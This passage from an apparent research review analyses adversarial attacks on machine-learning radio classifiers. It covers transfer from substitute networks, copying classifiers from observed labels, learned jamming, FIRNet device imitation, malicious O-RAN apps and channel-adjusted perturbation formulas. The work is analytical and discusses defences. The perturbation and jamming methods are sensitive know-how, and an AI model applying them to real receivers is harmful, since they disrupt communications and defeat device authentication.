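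The jump from 19% to 71% occurs because the larger perturbation can reach a decision boundary in more windows. It can't come from a better match between the networks, because FGSM sends the same pattern of signs at every budget and changes only its size, so the share of correct signs stays the same. A2 and A3 show a similar jump between the first two budgets, but they then retain almost 90% of the effect at ε = 0.25, whereas Atr retains 72%. Zhang and colleagues write that Atr shows "more variance than other attacks". They give one accuracy per budget, so "variance" must refer to these uneven changes across budgets rather than to a spread over repeated trials.

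It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from the training data, because the Atr attacker also computes each perturbation from its own copy of the signal, which differs slightly from the defender's. The attackers in A1 to A4 have the defender's copy. The difference between the two copies is about as strong as an FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.20. Noise of that strength rarely changes a label, but it may well change the signs of some slopes. Running the Atr substitute on the defender's copy of each window, and the A1 substitute on the attacker's copy, would separate the two causes.

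The attacks lost much less effectiveness in the other Atr results. Against the convolutional protocol classifier, FGSM did nearly as much damage in Atr as in A1. Zhang and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is more vulnerable than the recurrent one to an attacker with limited knowledge of the data. PGD gave a similar result on the recurrent classifier, where A1 and Atr came closest to the white-box attack. The PGD result is odd because PGD adapts more closely to its substitute than FGSM does, so it should also have weakened if different noise had left the Atr substitute with badly wrong gradients.

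The weak FGSM result at ε = 0.05 is therefore an exception among the Atr tests, and it may be partly due to a single training run. The group ran only A1 to A4 on the modulation data, so that data provides no check. The windows of RML2016.10a already include noise and channel effects, so nobody can produce a second reception of the same transmission from the published windows alone.

### Near-copies in the protocol data

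The heavy overlap between the protocol windows makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. If a protocol's 5,000 windows are consecutive, they contain only enough signal for ten non-overlapping windows. At 20 million samples a second, the lowest rate that captures a 20 MHz channel, that signal lasts less than 0.3 milliseconds. The group added the noise before cutting the windows, so neighbouring windows share noise as well as signal.

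Whether this matters for the test results depends on how the group divided the windows. In the 2024 paper, 60% went to training, 20% to validation (tuning the network and deciding when to stop training) and 20% to testing. If the division was random, each immediate neighbour of a test window would have a 40% chance of being in the validation or test set. About 84% of test windows would therefore have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and about 97% would have a training window within two steps. If the 70/30 division in the 2022 paper was also random, 91% of test windows would have an immediate neighbour in the training set.

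Splitting the windows by time would avoid most of this. If the first 3,000 windows of each protocol were used for training, the next 1,000 for validation and the last 1,000 for testing, the validation windows would separate the other two sets, and no test window would share a sample with a training window. A 70/30 split by time has no such gap, so about a third of the test windows would overlap the end of the training set.

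The papers don't describe which method the group used, but another of its experiments gives a clue. Zhang and colleagues applied to each test window the perturbation computed for another window a fixed number of places away in the test set. On the modulation data, a shift of one place weakened the attack as much as any larger shift, which they attribute to the test windows being shuffled. On the protocol data, the attack weakened gradually as the shift grew and levelled off only after about 50 places, so those test windows must have been in time order.

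That rules out a shuffled test set, but not a random choice of windows that the group then kept in order. A random fifth of the windows would lie about five samples apart on average, so 50 places would correspond to about 250 samples, compared with 50 samples if the group had divided the data by time. When the group shifted perturbations by single samples instead, the effect levelled off at around 100 samples, which is between those two figures and doesn't show which division the group used. The recurrent classifier's 91% accuracy is mild evidence against a random division, because a network with hundreds of units per layer could be expected to do better on near-copies of its training data.

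If there are near-copies, the data contain few independent windows, and a network may learn details of the particular noise as well as the properties of the protocols. The A1 substitute trains on the same noise as the defender's network, so it could learn the same details and produce perturbations that work unusually well against that network. The Atr substitute would miss those details because it trains on different noise. Some of the gap between 95% and 19% at ε = 0.05 could then come from shared noise that no outsider would have, in which case A1 would be the misleading result rather than Atr.

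The shared bits have the opposite effect. The Atr attacker trains on the same waveforms as the defender and, under a random division, on those in the test windows too. Someone who recorded the same transmitters an hour later would get different bits and would have to rely on what the protocols have in common. The defender would probably do better against that attacker than it does in the Atr results. A cleaner experiment would use separate transmissions, with different bits, for training the defender's network, training the attacker's network and testing.

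The modulation data have a milder form of the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that successive windows of RML2016.10a overlap by 64 of their 128 samples. They train on half of the windows, so if the split is random, about three quarters of the test windows with two neighbours share half of their samples with at least one training window. A window that shares half of its samples with another is far from a copy of it, and this set contains many more independent signals, so the results for A1 to A4 on VT-CNN2 are less open to doubt than those on the protocols.

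### Listening from somewhere else

In 2020, Kim, Sagduyu and their co-authors simulated an attacker that listens from a different place than the defender. The defender is a device that checks whether a shared channel is free before transmitting. A convolutional network labels 16 I/Q samples as "signal" or "noise", and the device transmits only if the label is "noise". If the network mislabels a signal as noise, the device transmits over someone else's message.

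The attacker trains a substitute for the defender's network on its own recordings of the channel. It gets the labels by watching the defender, since a transmission means that the defender's network has just classified the received signal as noise. These labels include the defender's mistakes, but this doesn't hurt the attacker, whose goal is to imitate the network. The simulated channels again model distance, obstacles and fading. The group placed the attacker at seven positions, so each substitute learned from a different distribution of received signals.

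Training the substitute on inputs distributed differently from the defender's severely limited the attack. Kim and his co-authors conclude that transfer between wireless classifiers is not easy to achieve, because the channel can make the substitute very different from the defender's network. This result is much worse for the attacker than most of the Atr results, even though the attacker lacks the defender's data in those tests too.

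The task may explain part of the difference. In a window of 16 samples, energy is almost the only evidence that a signal is present. To make a signal look like noise, the attacker has to cancel some of that energy, so the perturbation must oppose the signal as the defender receives it. If the signal has amplitude 1 and the perturbation has amplitude 0.3, a perturbation that arrives exactly opposed lowers the energy from 1 to 0.49. One that arrives a quarter of a cycle off raises it to 1.09, and one that arrives in step with the signal raises it to 1.69. An attacker who computes the perturbation from its own faded copy of the signal has no reliable way to get the phase right, and a wrong phase can make the signal easier to detect.

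The small input also makes the attack less tolerant of errors. A window of 16 samples has 32 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a protocol window. If all slopes have the same size, the computed perturbation is at most 5.7 times as effective as a typical random one on the short window, and 32 times on the protocol window. To match the typical effect of a random perturbation, the attacker needs about 59% of the signs right on the short window, but only 52% on the protocol window. A mismatch that would weaken an attack on a long window could therefore make an attack on a short one worthless.

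An attacker's distance from the signal source determines what it records for training, and its distance from the defender determines how much of the perturbation's power arrives. In free space, doubling the distance to the defender reduces the received power by 6 dB, the same as halving ε, which weakens even a white-box attack considerably. A low success rate far from the defender therefore does not by itself show that the substitute was poor.

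An experiment could isolate the effect of the training data by giving the attacker the defender's own network at each position and changing nothing else. Any increase in the attack's success would show how much the attacker had lost by training on its own recordings. A rougher test would compare two attacker positions at the same distance from the defender but at different distances from the source.

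The two sets of results are compatible because they assume different channels. Atr describes an attacker whose reception is nearly identical to the defender's, as it might be if the two antennas were side by side with a clear view of the transmitter. The attacker in the fading simulation receives signals with a different strength and phase from the defender's. Most real attackers would be closer to the second case, so the Atr figures are better treated as an upper range for attackers who train on their own recordings. It is still unknown how far below that range a distant attacker would fall against a 512-sample protocol classifier, because the severe losses come from a much smaller network with an easier task.

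### How shared data inflate success in image tests

Because image researchers can readily share training data, it has been easy to overlook how much this sharing helps attacks. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 attack methods, most of them designed for transfer. The attackers were supposed to know nothing about the target when these methods were tested, but in every case the substitute and the target distinguished the same classes, and in nearly every case they were also trained on the same dataset.

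To avoid using the defender's training data, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google's image search. They chose 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which cut the data by about a quarter, and trained substitute classifiers on about 1,000 pictures per class. Some substitutes distinguished only two classes, while others distinguished 14 or 25. They then trained a separate network, the generator, to produce perturbations that fooled one substitute or several at once. The targets were three standard networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of pictures in 1,000 classes.

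For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes that had also been through ImageNet training and so shared both data and classes with the targets. The figures are the average number of percentage points by which the target's accuracy fell. (For the largest set of classes, the paper has 25 in its text and 24 in its results.)

| Substitutes used together | Own data, 2 classes | Own data, 14 classes | Own data, 25 classes | Target's data and 1,000 classes |
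|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not given | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not given | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

With 25 classes, an attacker who gathers its own pictures loses 4 to 14 points compared with one who has the target's data, and keeps 81% to 93% of the effect. Sharing the target's data inflates success rates, as Jalwana and colleagues argue, but an attacker can do much of the damage without it. A poor choice of classes causes a larger loss. With the same three networks, going from two classes to 25 raised the damage by 20 points, five times the gain from then adding the target's data and full list of classes.

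The last column changes both the data and the classes, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. It also changes the amount of training, because training on all of ImageNet uses far more pictures than training on 25 classes. Some of the gain may therefore come from better substitutes rather than from knowledge of the target.

Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the roles, using the ImageNet networks as substitutes and the networks trained on their own pictures as targets. The average drop in accuracy was 31 points for targets with two classes, 38 for 14 classes and about 50 for 25. They conclude that networks with fewer classes are harder to fool and that transfer improves as the numbers of classes get closer. The individual results are less regular than the averages. One set of three substitutes caused a smaller drop against targets with 25 classes (27 points) than against targets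 with two (34 points).

Their explanation, like one of the general theories of transfer, rests on shared training data. They add that networks with the same design can represent the data differently if their classes overlap only in part. They state this as a lemma with a corollary but support it with examples rather than a proof. Pictures of the regions that matter to each network show that networks with more classes pick out the object more precisely. A network that separates only two classes can rely on almost any difference between them.

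For radio, this means that what an attacker may know also includes the list of signal types that the defender's classifier distinguishes. Every attacker in the Arizona series has the correct list. A real attacker might train on the three protocols it expects in a band while the defender's network also recognises radar, or include five modulations where the defender has eleven. The image results suggest that too short a list could weaken the attack more than having to make its own recordings would, provided the recordings are good. Images that an attacker collects itself are usually good, because a photograph of a tank from Flickr resembles one from ImageNet more closely than a faded signal resembles a clean one.

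### Missing both the data and the design

The Arizona group withholds the training data from the attacker in one experiment and the classifier's design in others, but never both, although an outsider would normally have neither. If the two losses were independent, one could estimate the retained effect without either by multiplying the retained effects of A4 and Atr and dividing by that of A1, since all three include the loss from unknown weights. For FGSM on the recurrent classifier, this gives about 5% at ε = 0.05, 39% at 0.15 and 46% at 0.25, which would leave accuracies of roughly 90%, 67% and 54%. These figures are guesses, not measurements. A substitute of the wrong type may already miss most of what depends on the exact data, in which case the combined loss would be smaller.

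Two radio experiments outside that series come closer to testing a real outsider, and their results conflict. In the hardest fingerprinting test by Ma and his co-authors, the attacker used a different type of network, trained on different devices, and still misled the defender on most packets. But the perturbation didn't have to pass through a channel, and the attack used one strong pattern for all packets, which depends less on details of the current signal than FGSM does. In the end-to-end radios of Ho and his co-authors, the attacker had neither the target network nor its waveforms, and nearly all messages still arrived correctly when there was little noise.

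An attacker may also be wrong about the form of the defender's input data. Some classifiers work on the I/Q samples in order of time, others on their Fourier transform, which lists how much of the signal lies at each frequency. *Mitigating Adversarial Interference in Deep Learning-based Wireless Signal Classification Receivers*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, reports that classifiers trained on either form resist perturbations designed to fool classifiers trained on the other. The original samples can be recovered exactly from the transform, so both networks have the same information. The poor transfer must therefore come from the features the networks learn from each form, or from the way a limit on each component shapes the perturbation. Changes of equal size to every time sample generally do not produce changes of equal size at every frequency.

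A defender could keep this choice of input form secret more easily than the transmissions, which anyone in range can record. But it is easier to guess than the weights because only a few forms are common. An attacker who suspected a frequency-domain classifier could train a substitute on each form and look for a perturbation that misled every substitute.

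## Learning from the classifier's visible behaviour

An attacker with neither the network nor its training data may still be able to watch how the defender reacts to signals. For example, if a device stays silent whenever its classifier detects another transmission, the silence reveals the label. Flowers and colleagues use the term "oracle" for a source that labels a limited number of inputs for the attacker, either through a software interface or through a transmission the attacker can observe.

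### Scores, labels and actions

The classifier's most informative output is its full list of scores. An attacker can change one number in the input slightly and measure how much the score for the correct type changes, which gives the slope for that number. Doing this for every number in a protocol window takes 1,025 queries, including one for the unchanged window, and gives an estimate of the whole gradient without the weights.

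A label reveals much less, because the attacker learns nothing from small changes to an input until that input is close to the decision boundary. A label carries at most 1.6 bits of information if there are three possible protocols, and at most 3.5 bits if there are eleven possible modulations. An action, such as transmitting or staying silent, often carries only one bit.

In image research, *Blacklight* (2020) reports that even the most efficient attacks issue thousands of queries to produce one perturbed image, while *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) gives a range of hundreds to thousands. For attackers who see only labels, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports up to tens of thousands. These queries are nearly identical to one another, which is a problem over the air because a protocol window lasts about 26 microseconds and the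 defender won't receive the same one again unless the attacker transmits it, with new noise each time.

An attacker can get around this in two ways. The first is to search for a universal perturbation, trying it on a different input each time. *You Only Query Once* (2021) reports patterns that fooled classifiers on more than 60–70% of ImageNet pictures after a search that queried each picture only once. The second is to copy the classifier by recording its inputs and outputs and training a substitute on them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that copying takes fewer queries when the classifier returns scores, but that labels can suffice with more queries. Copying suits radio because the attacker can use signals already on the air.

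*Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) applied this idea to a convolutional and an LSTM classifier trained on RML2016.10a. The attacker built a substitute from 10% of the test examples, which would be 11,000 windows if the test set was half of the data. Perturbed signals that fooled the substitute also clearly lowered the accuracy of both classifiers. Lin and his co-authors likewise labelled their substitute's training data by querying the defender. In both papers the attacker got the labels directly and did not have to infer them from transmissions.

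### Learning when to jam

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018), an early study of learning from a classifier's actions, gave the attacker one bit of information at a time. It simulated a transmitter, its receiver, a jammer and a background source that occupies the channel at irregular times. The transmitter's classifier uses the last ten signal-strength readings to decide whether the channel is idle. If a packet arrives intact, the receiver sends a short acknowledgement (ACK).

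The jammer takes its own ten readings and notes whether an ACK follows. It collects 1,000 such samples, half for training and half for testing, and trains a network with two layers of 50 units to predict successful packets. It then jams the time slots in which it expects a successful packet. This network isn't an exact copy of the transmitter's classifier, because the two radios receive different signals and predict different things.

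The jammer learns when to transmit, but it transmits ordinary interference rather than an adversarial perturbation. On average, this interference is about as strong at the receiver as the signal. The transmitter's classifier made no errors in the test, and the transmitter's packets failed because the receiver couldn't decode them. The results therefore show how much a jammer can learn from ACKs, but not how easily it could mislead a classifier.

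Without jamming, 383 packets arrived in 500 slots, a throughput of 0.766 packets per slot. The jammer missed 16 of these packets and jammed 17 of the other 117 slots by mistake. With jamming, 25 packets arrived, which reduced throughput to 0.050. Nine jammed packets must therefore have got through, probably because of favourable fading. Random jamming reduced throughput to 0.383, and a jammer that reacted to signal strength above a fixed threshold reduced it to 0.140.

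The random jammer was active in half of the slots, while the trained one jammed 384 of 500. The threshold jammer's error rates appear to be shares of all 500 slots, in which case it jammed 382 and can be compared fairly with the trained jammer. If the random jammer had been equally active, throughput would have been about 0.18, compared with about 0.14 for the threshold jammer and 0.05 for the trained one.

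Moving the jammer showed the separate effects of prediction accuracy and interference strength on throughput. When the jammer was farther from the background source but the same distance from the receiver, it missed up to 22% of successful packets, and throughput rose to 0.182. When it was farther from the receiver instead, it predicted as well as before, but throughput rose to 0.558 because less interference reached the receiver.

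Erpek and colleagues also tried to shorten the observation period. With only ten real samples, the jammer missed 21.4% of successful packets and raised false alarms in 19.8% of the other slots. They then used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Adding 500 artificial samples reduced the two error rates to 10.7% and 7.6%, close to the 10.9% and 4.5% with 500 real ones. At one reading per second, this cut preparation from 500 seconds to 33. The artificial samples contain no information about the channel beyond what is in the ten real ones, so the result may depend heavily on which ten the jammer collected.

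### Deliberate errors as a defence

The transmitter can defend itself by misleading the jammer. In a chosen share of slots, it acts against its classifier's output, staying silent on an idle channel or transmitting on a busy one. It picks the slots in which its classifier is most confident, since these are the easiest for the jammer to predict.

| Slots with a deliberate error | Successful packets the jammer misses | False alarms | Throughput under attack |
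|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.18% | 14.53% | 0.050 |
| 10% | 17.53% | 23.68% | 0.132 |
| 20% | 32.80% | 33.33% | 0.216 |
| 30% | 33.92% | 38.25% | 0.194 |

The best setting, 20%, raises throughput to 0.216, which is 28% of its value without a jammer. Erpek and his co-authors retuned the jammer's network for every setting, so the improvement doesn't come from a poorly tuned jammer.

Even with no jammer present, deliberate errors in 20% of slots would lower throughput from 0.766 to about 0.61. Against jammers that don't learn from ACKs, the defence only reduces throughput, from 0.383 to 0.306 under random jamming and from 0.140 to 0.120 under threshold jamming. The transmitter may not know which kind of jammer it faces, so it adjusts the share of errors by monitoring its own throughput.

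The defence works by spoiling the jammer's training data, so it can't undo what the jammer learned before the defence began. A jammer that kept its old network would waste power on slots in which the transmitter deliberately stayed silent, but it would still hit nearly all the packets sent on an idle channel, and throughput would remain at about 0.05 or lower. The transmitter therefore has to start making deliberate errors before there is evidence that anyone is listening.

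### FIRNet and the imitation of a device

In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) used feedback to shape the signal itself. In the black-box part of their study, which concerns radio fingerprinting, the attacker sends its own Wi-Fi signal and tries to make the defender attribute it to a particular legitimate device, so this is imitation rather than jamming.

FIRNet, a network designed for this attack, consists of finite impulse response filters. Each filter outputs a weighted sum of the current input sample and several earlier ones, using complex weights that can change both amplitude and phase. Training starts with weights that leave the signal unchanged. The attacker transmits a batch of filtered signals, observes the target's output and adjusts the weights to raise the score of the device it wants to imitate. The target network stays fixed throughout.

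Restuccia and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who can obtain the target's label for any signal it chooses, and they suggest ACKs as one-bit feedback. But their loss for training FIRNet uses the target's full list of scores, which a radio wouldn't normally broadcast. Scores also don't directly supply the gradients needed for training. The paper calls stochastic gradient descent suitable but doesn't explain how the attacker would get those gradients through an unknown network and channel. It also doesn't give a total number of queries. The batches contained 100 windows, so a hundred training steps with fresh transmissions would take 10,000 queries.

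The target was a convolutional classifier that distinguished five nominally identical software-defined radios with 59% accuracy. When the attacking radios sent unmodified signals, the classifier attributed 20% of them to the intended device, the rate expected from guessing. Replaying recordings of the legitimate devices raised this to only 30%, because the channel altered the signals again. FIRNet reached 79% with a limit of 1 on the filter weights, and 97% with 20 weights and a limit of 10.

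The classifier attributed 97% of the imitations to the intended device but recognised only 59% of genuine signals, so FIRNet probably exaggerated the features the classifier relied on. The result shows that a filter can exploit a weak five-device classifier when its scores are available, but it does not show that an attacker could do the same from ACKs.

### Copying a classifier inside an open network

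Some mobile networks now make a classifier's inputs and predictions visible to other software. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), controllers run applications from different vendors that share data about the network. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues assume that one of these applications is malicious in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025). It reads another application's data and predictions, trains a substitute model on them, and writes perturbed data back to the shared database. The attacker sends nothing over the air, so the attack depends on excessive access rights rather than a nearby transmitter.

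Their main target was a convolutional classifier that uses spectrograms to detect whether a jammer is present. They trained five substitutes on the labels they observed from the target and measured how often each substitute's labels matched the target's. The last two columns give the target's accuracy under FGSM and under a universal perturbation. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Substitute | Agreement with the target | Accuracy left by FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy left by a universal perturbation, ε = 0.5 |
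|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 22.0% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 89.9% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 97.2% | 72.0% |

A substitute could copy the target's labels almost perfectly without copying its gradients. ResNet50 matched the target's labels as often as the substitute with the target's own design did, but its FGSM perturbation only reduced the target's accuracy to 71%, compared with 22% for the other substitute. This resembles the Arizona results at a small budget, where A1 was far more effective than A2. An attacker can measure label agreement from the recorded labels but can't measure how well the gradients match.

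At the larger budget, DenseNet121 nearly matched the substitute of the same design. Gajjar and colleagues used 350 observed predictions to compare ways of computing perturbations. They also compared their attack with the white-box attack in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), in which the malicious application knows the model in detail. The attack computed on a copied model needed a budget only 0.09 higher than the white-box attack for a similar effect.

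The second target was an application that switches cells on and off to save power. All the substitutes except the single-layer one agreed with it more than 99% of the time. At ε = 0.5, a universal perturbation made on MobileNet produced the wrong decision the attacker wanted in 69% of cases, compared with 79% for the target's own design. DenseNet, which had been very effective against the first target, had a success rate of only 32%. The attack procedure chooses the substitute with the highest agreement. Excluding the target's own design, that would have been ResNet, which had a success rate of 59%.

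### What a radio receiver gives away

An attacker can't observe how a passive eavesdropper responds, because the eavesdropper records and classifies signals without transmitting and may use the labels much later or in secret. A regulator's monitoring station is similar, since the attacker can't infer from an inspector's visit how the station classified a particular window. Against such defenders, an attacker without leaked information has to rely on a substitute classifier trained without feedback.

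Devices that share spectrum reveal more, because they act on each classification almost immediately. The attacker that Kim and his co-authors simulated at different positions got its labels this way. Ordinary communication links also produce ACKs. *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (2020), a shorter paper by the group behind FIRNet, points out that an attacker close enough to disturb a receiver can overhear them. But an ACK normally means that the receiver decoded a packet. It reveals a classifier's label only if the receiver accepts or rejects packets based on that label, as it might when checking a device's fingerprint.

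Labels inferred from actions also contain errors. A device may stay silent because it has nothing to send, or a packet may fail because of fading. If the attacker gets a two-valued label wrong at random with probability q, any relation between the signal and the label appears weaker by a factor of 1 − 2q. The attacker then needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many observations to measure it equally well, which is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Erpek et al. avoid this problem by assuming that the jammer always detects ACKs correctly, on the grounds that radios usually send them in a robust code.

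Collecting more observations averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If a device regularly stays silent for reasons unrelated to its classifier, the substitute will learn that pattern as well. The attacker also needs the channel and the defender's behaviour to stay the same while it collects data, which becomes less likely as the number of observations grows.

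## Not knowing the signal, the channel or the timing

An attacker with a perfect copy of the defender's network may still be unable to compute an FGSM perturbation in time. The gradient depends on the whole window of samples, and by the time the attacker has received that window, the defender has too. The channel also weakens the attacker's signal and shifts its phase, and the signal must line up with the right samples. Experiments that add a perturbation to stored samples avoid all three problems. Tests that include some of these problems find that attacks become much less effective, although most are simulations and none includes them all.

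### One pattern for every signal

An attacker who can't wait for the signal can prepare a universal perturbation in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson adapted the idea from image research to modulation classifiers. They tested a white-box attack on each signal and a single fixed vector computed by an attacker who had the training data but not the network. Flowers and colleagues point out that this vector also works regardless of when it arrives.

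One way to find such a vector is principal component analysis (PCA). Kim and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each of a set of recorded signals, stack the results as rows of a table, and take the first principal component, the direction along which the rows vary most. The attacker then transmits that pattern at full power.

A fixed pattern can't adapt to differences between signals. Suppose two signals have gradients (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1), and ε = 0.1. FGSM raises the loss by 0.10 on each. The fixed pattern (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises it by 0.10 on the first signal but only 0.02 on the second, an average of 0.06. Changing the signs of the pattern's second and fourth components swaps the two increases and leaves the average the same.

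Modulated signals can be even less favourable. Inverting every sample of a BPSK signal gives another BPSK signal with the opposite bits. If a network scores every signal and its inverse alike, its gradients at the two are exact opposites. To first order, a fixed perturbation that raises the classifier's loss on one therefore lowers it by the same amount on the other. A universal perturbation then has to be strong enough that the first-order approximation no longer holds, perhaps working by adding features of another modulation. That would fit the fingerprinting results of Ma and his co-authors, in which strong universal perturbations made the classifier give nearly every packet the same label.

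PCA has a related weakness. A principal component defines an axis but not a direction along it, so two opposite perturbations fit it equally well. To first order, one raises the loss by as much as the other lowers it. The procedure Kim et al. published doesn't specify which one to use.

### Many patterns that resemble noise

A defender can also learn a fixed pattern. If the receiver knows part of the transmission, such as a pilot signal, it can subtract that part from what it receives and estimate the perturbation from the remainder. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, therefore trained a generator, a network that turns a random number z into a new universal perturbation G(z). Training looks for the generator with the highest

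average over x and z of L(x + G(z), y; θ)

Here x ranges over recorded signals, and y is the label the classifier gives x without an attack. Because the average covers many signals, the attacker doesn't need to know which one is being transmitted.

Four further conditions shape the patterns:

- The procedure scales down any perturbation that exceeds the power limit.
- It rotates each perturbation by a random angle during training, because an attacker can't expect to be in phase with the legitimate transmitter.
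- It rewards the generator for making successive patterns different, which makes them harder to estimate from pilots.
- It penalises patterns that a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish from Gaussian noise.

Bahramali and colleagues tested the last condition on an end-to-end autoencoder radio at an SPR of 6 dB. They scored the discriminator by F1, which combines missed perturbations and false alarms, and here 1 means perfect detection and about 0.5 means guessing. Without the condition, the score was 0.99. A moderate penalty lowered it to 0.61 and weakened the attack slightly. A penalty ten times as heavy lowered it to 0.53 but weakened the attack much more.

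This discriminator had one hidden layer of only 50 units, so a perturbation that evades it may not evade others. The perturbations in that radio contain 14 numbers, whereas a modulation window has 256, which would give a detector much more data.

On RML2016.10a, at an SNR of 10 dB and SPRs between 10 and 20 dB, the generator did not do significantly more damage than a single universal vector; its advantage there was that it resisted defences better. When Bahramali and his co-authors trained the generator on a substitute classifier, using data from the same distribution as the defender's, the attack was only slightly weaker than in the white-box case.

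These comparisons show how much an attacker loses by varying the pattern or lacking the network, but not how much it loses by not knowing the signal. Measuring that would also require an attack computed for each current signal under the same phase errors. The Arizona group's experiment with perturbations computed for other windows gives a rough indication. On the protocol data, Zhang and colleagues found that such a perturbation did clearly less damage than one computed for the current window, but still more than AWGN of equal power. FGSM perturbations aren't designed for reuse, so a perturbation designed to be universal should retain more of the effect.

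### What the channel does to a perturbation

Because the defender receives Hₐη rather than η, the first-order change in the loss is g · (Hₐη), where g is again the gradient of the defender's network. If the attacker's total power is limited, so that η has at most length ρ, the best choice and its gain are

η = ρ Hₐ*g / ‖Hₐ*g‖, gain = ρ ‖Hₐ*g‖

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate of each sample's channel factor, which has the same size but shifts the phase the opposite way. This cancels the channel's own phase shift, so every sample arrives in the phase that raises the loss. The formula also puts most of the power into samples that the channel transmits well. Kim and colleagues call this the maximum received perturbation power attack.

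Channel inversion, a more obvious approach, wastes power. It divides the desired perturbation by the channel so that the perturbation arrives with exactly the intended shape. Suppose two samples both have a slope of 1, the channel passes the first at full strength and the second at a tenth, and ρ = 1. Inversion puts almost all of the power into the second sample to compensate for the weak channel, and the gain is 0.20, whereas the formula above puts almost all of it into the first sample, and the gain is 1.00.

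An attacker who ignored the channel would divide the power equally and raise the loss by 0.78, more than inversion would. But if the channel also rotated the first sample's phase by 180 degrees, the same transmission would lower the loss by 0.64. Phase errors are therefore more serious than errors in strength, because they can make the attack help the defender.

The third method of Kim and his co-authors minimises the squared difference between the perturbation that arrives and a scaled copy of the desired one, η⁰. For sample j with channel factor hⱼ, the solution has the form

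ηⱼ = γ hⱼ* η⁰ⱼ / (|hⱼ|² + λ)

where γ scales the desired perturbation and λ keeps the total power within the limit. If λ is zero, this is channel inversion. If λ is much larger than |hⱼ|², the denominator is nearly constant and the method approaches the maximum-power attack. It therefore covers the range between the two.

### Results when the channel is known, partly known or ignored

Kim and colleagues simulated these attacks against VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker's channel had random fading, shadowing and path loss at ten times the reference distance. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) but didn't state numerical values, so their findings can only be read as rankings.

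At low PNR, the attack that Sadeghi and Larsson designed without accounting for a channel hardly did better than no attack. Channel inversion was also weak. The maximum-power attack was much stronger, and its untargeted version did the most damage at most power levels. An untargeted attack can move the signal in any direction that raises the loss, rather than only towards one of ten wrong modulations as a targeted attack does.

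An attacker who knows only the distribution of the channel can draw many random channels from it, compute the best perturbation for each, and take the first principal component of the results. Kim and his co-authors compared this attack, which uses the exact signal, with a universal one that uses the exact channel. To make the universal perturbation, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each perturbation into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They trained it on 2,000 samples, then averaged the compressed forms of 40 perturbations, decoded the average, and adjusted the result to the channel.

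When the attacker knew the exact channel but not the signal, the universal attack did more damage than the attack with the exact signal and only the channel's distribution. It even outperformed channel inversion, whose attacker knows both the signal and the channel exactly.

When the attacker knew neither the signal nor the exact channel, PCA and the autoencoder performed about equally well. The last attacker in the series also had no access to the defender's network and used a substitute. When the substitute had the same design but different training data, the attack was about as strong as the other attacks with limited channel information. When the substitute had an extra hidden layer of 256 units, the attack did no better at high PNR than one that ignored the channel. Lacking several kinds of information at once can thus remove most of the advantage of computing the perturbation.

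Two features of the simulation limit how far these rankings apply. The paper limits the attacker's transmit power but doesn't specify whether the PNR is measured before or after the channel. At the simulated distance, path loss alone would make the two values differ by at least 27 dB. The simulation also gives each sample its own fading factor. If those factors vary independently, they scramble an unadjusted perturbation, and its average first-order effect is zero.

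Real channels usually change more slowly. Restuccia and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat a channel as constant for a short period, the coherence time. If that period covers the whole window and there are no strong echoes, the channel rotates the whole perturbation by one angle, and the attack again keeps a share of its gain equal to the cosine of that angle. If all angles are equally likely and the attacker doesn't know the angle, the attack keeps at least half of its gain a third of the time and helps the defender half of the time. Doubling the amplitude would make up for the loss when the attack keeps at least half of its gain, but to first order no amount of power makes up for an angle beyond 90°.

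To know the angle, an attacker must know the path length very precisely. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so a 1.5-centimetre change in path length rotates the perturbation by 90°. An attacker could hardly calculate the angle from a map. It would need to measure the channel to the defender, which is difficult if the defender is a passive receiver.

### One perturbation for two receivers

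The best perturbation depends on the channel, so it affects only the receiver the attacker computed it for. Kim and colleagues tested two receivers whose networks had the same design but different training sets. A perturbation made for the first had no effect on the second. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the channels, although the networks also had different weights. Their explanation is plausible, because in the Arizona tests on VT-CNN2, different weights alone hardly weakened FGSM.

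To fool both receivers with one transmission, the attacker can combine their channel-adjusted gradients before choosing a direction:

η ∝ w₁ H₁*g₁ + w₂ H₂*g₂

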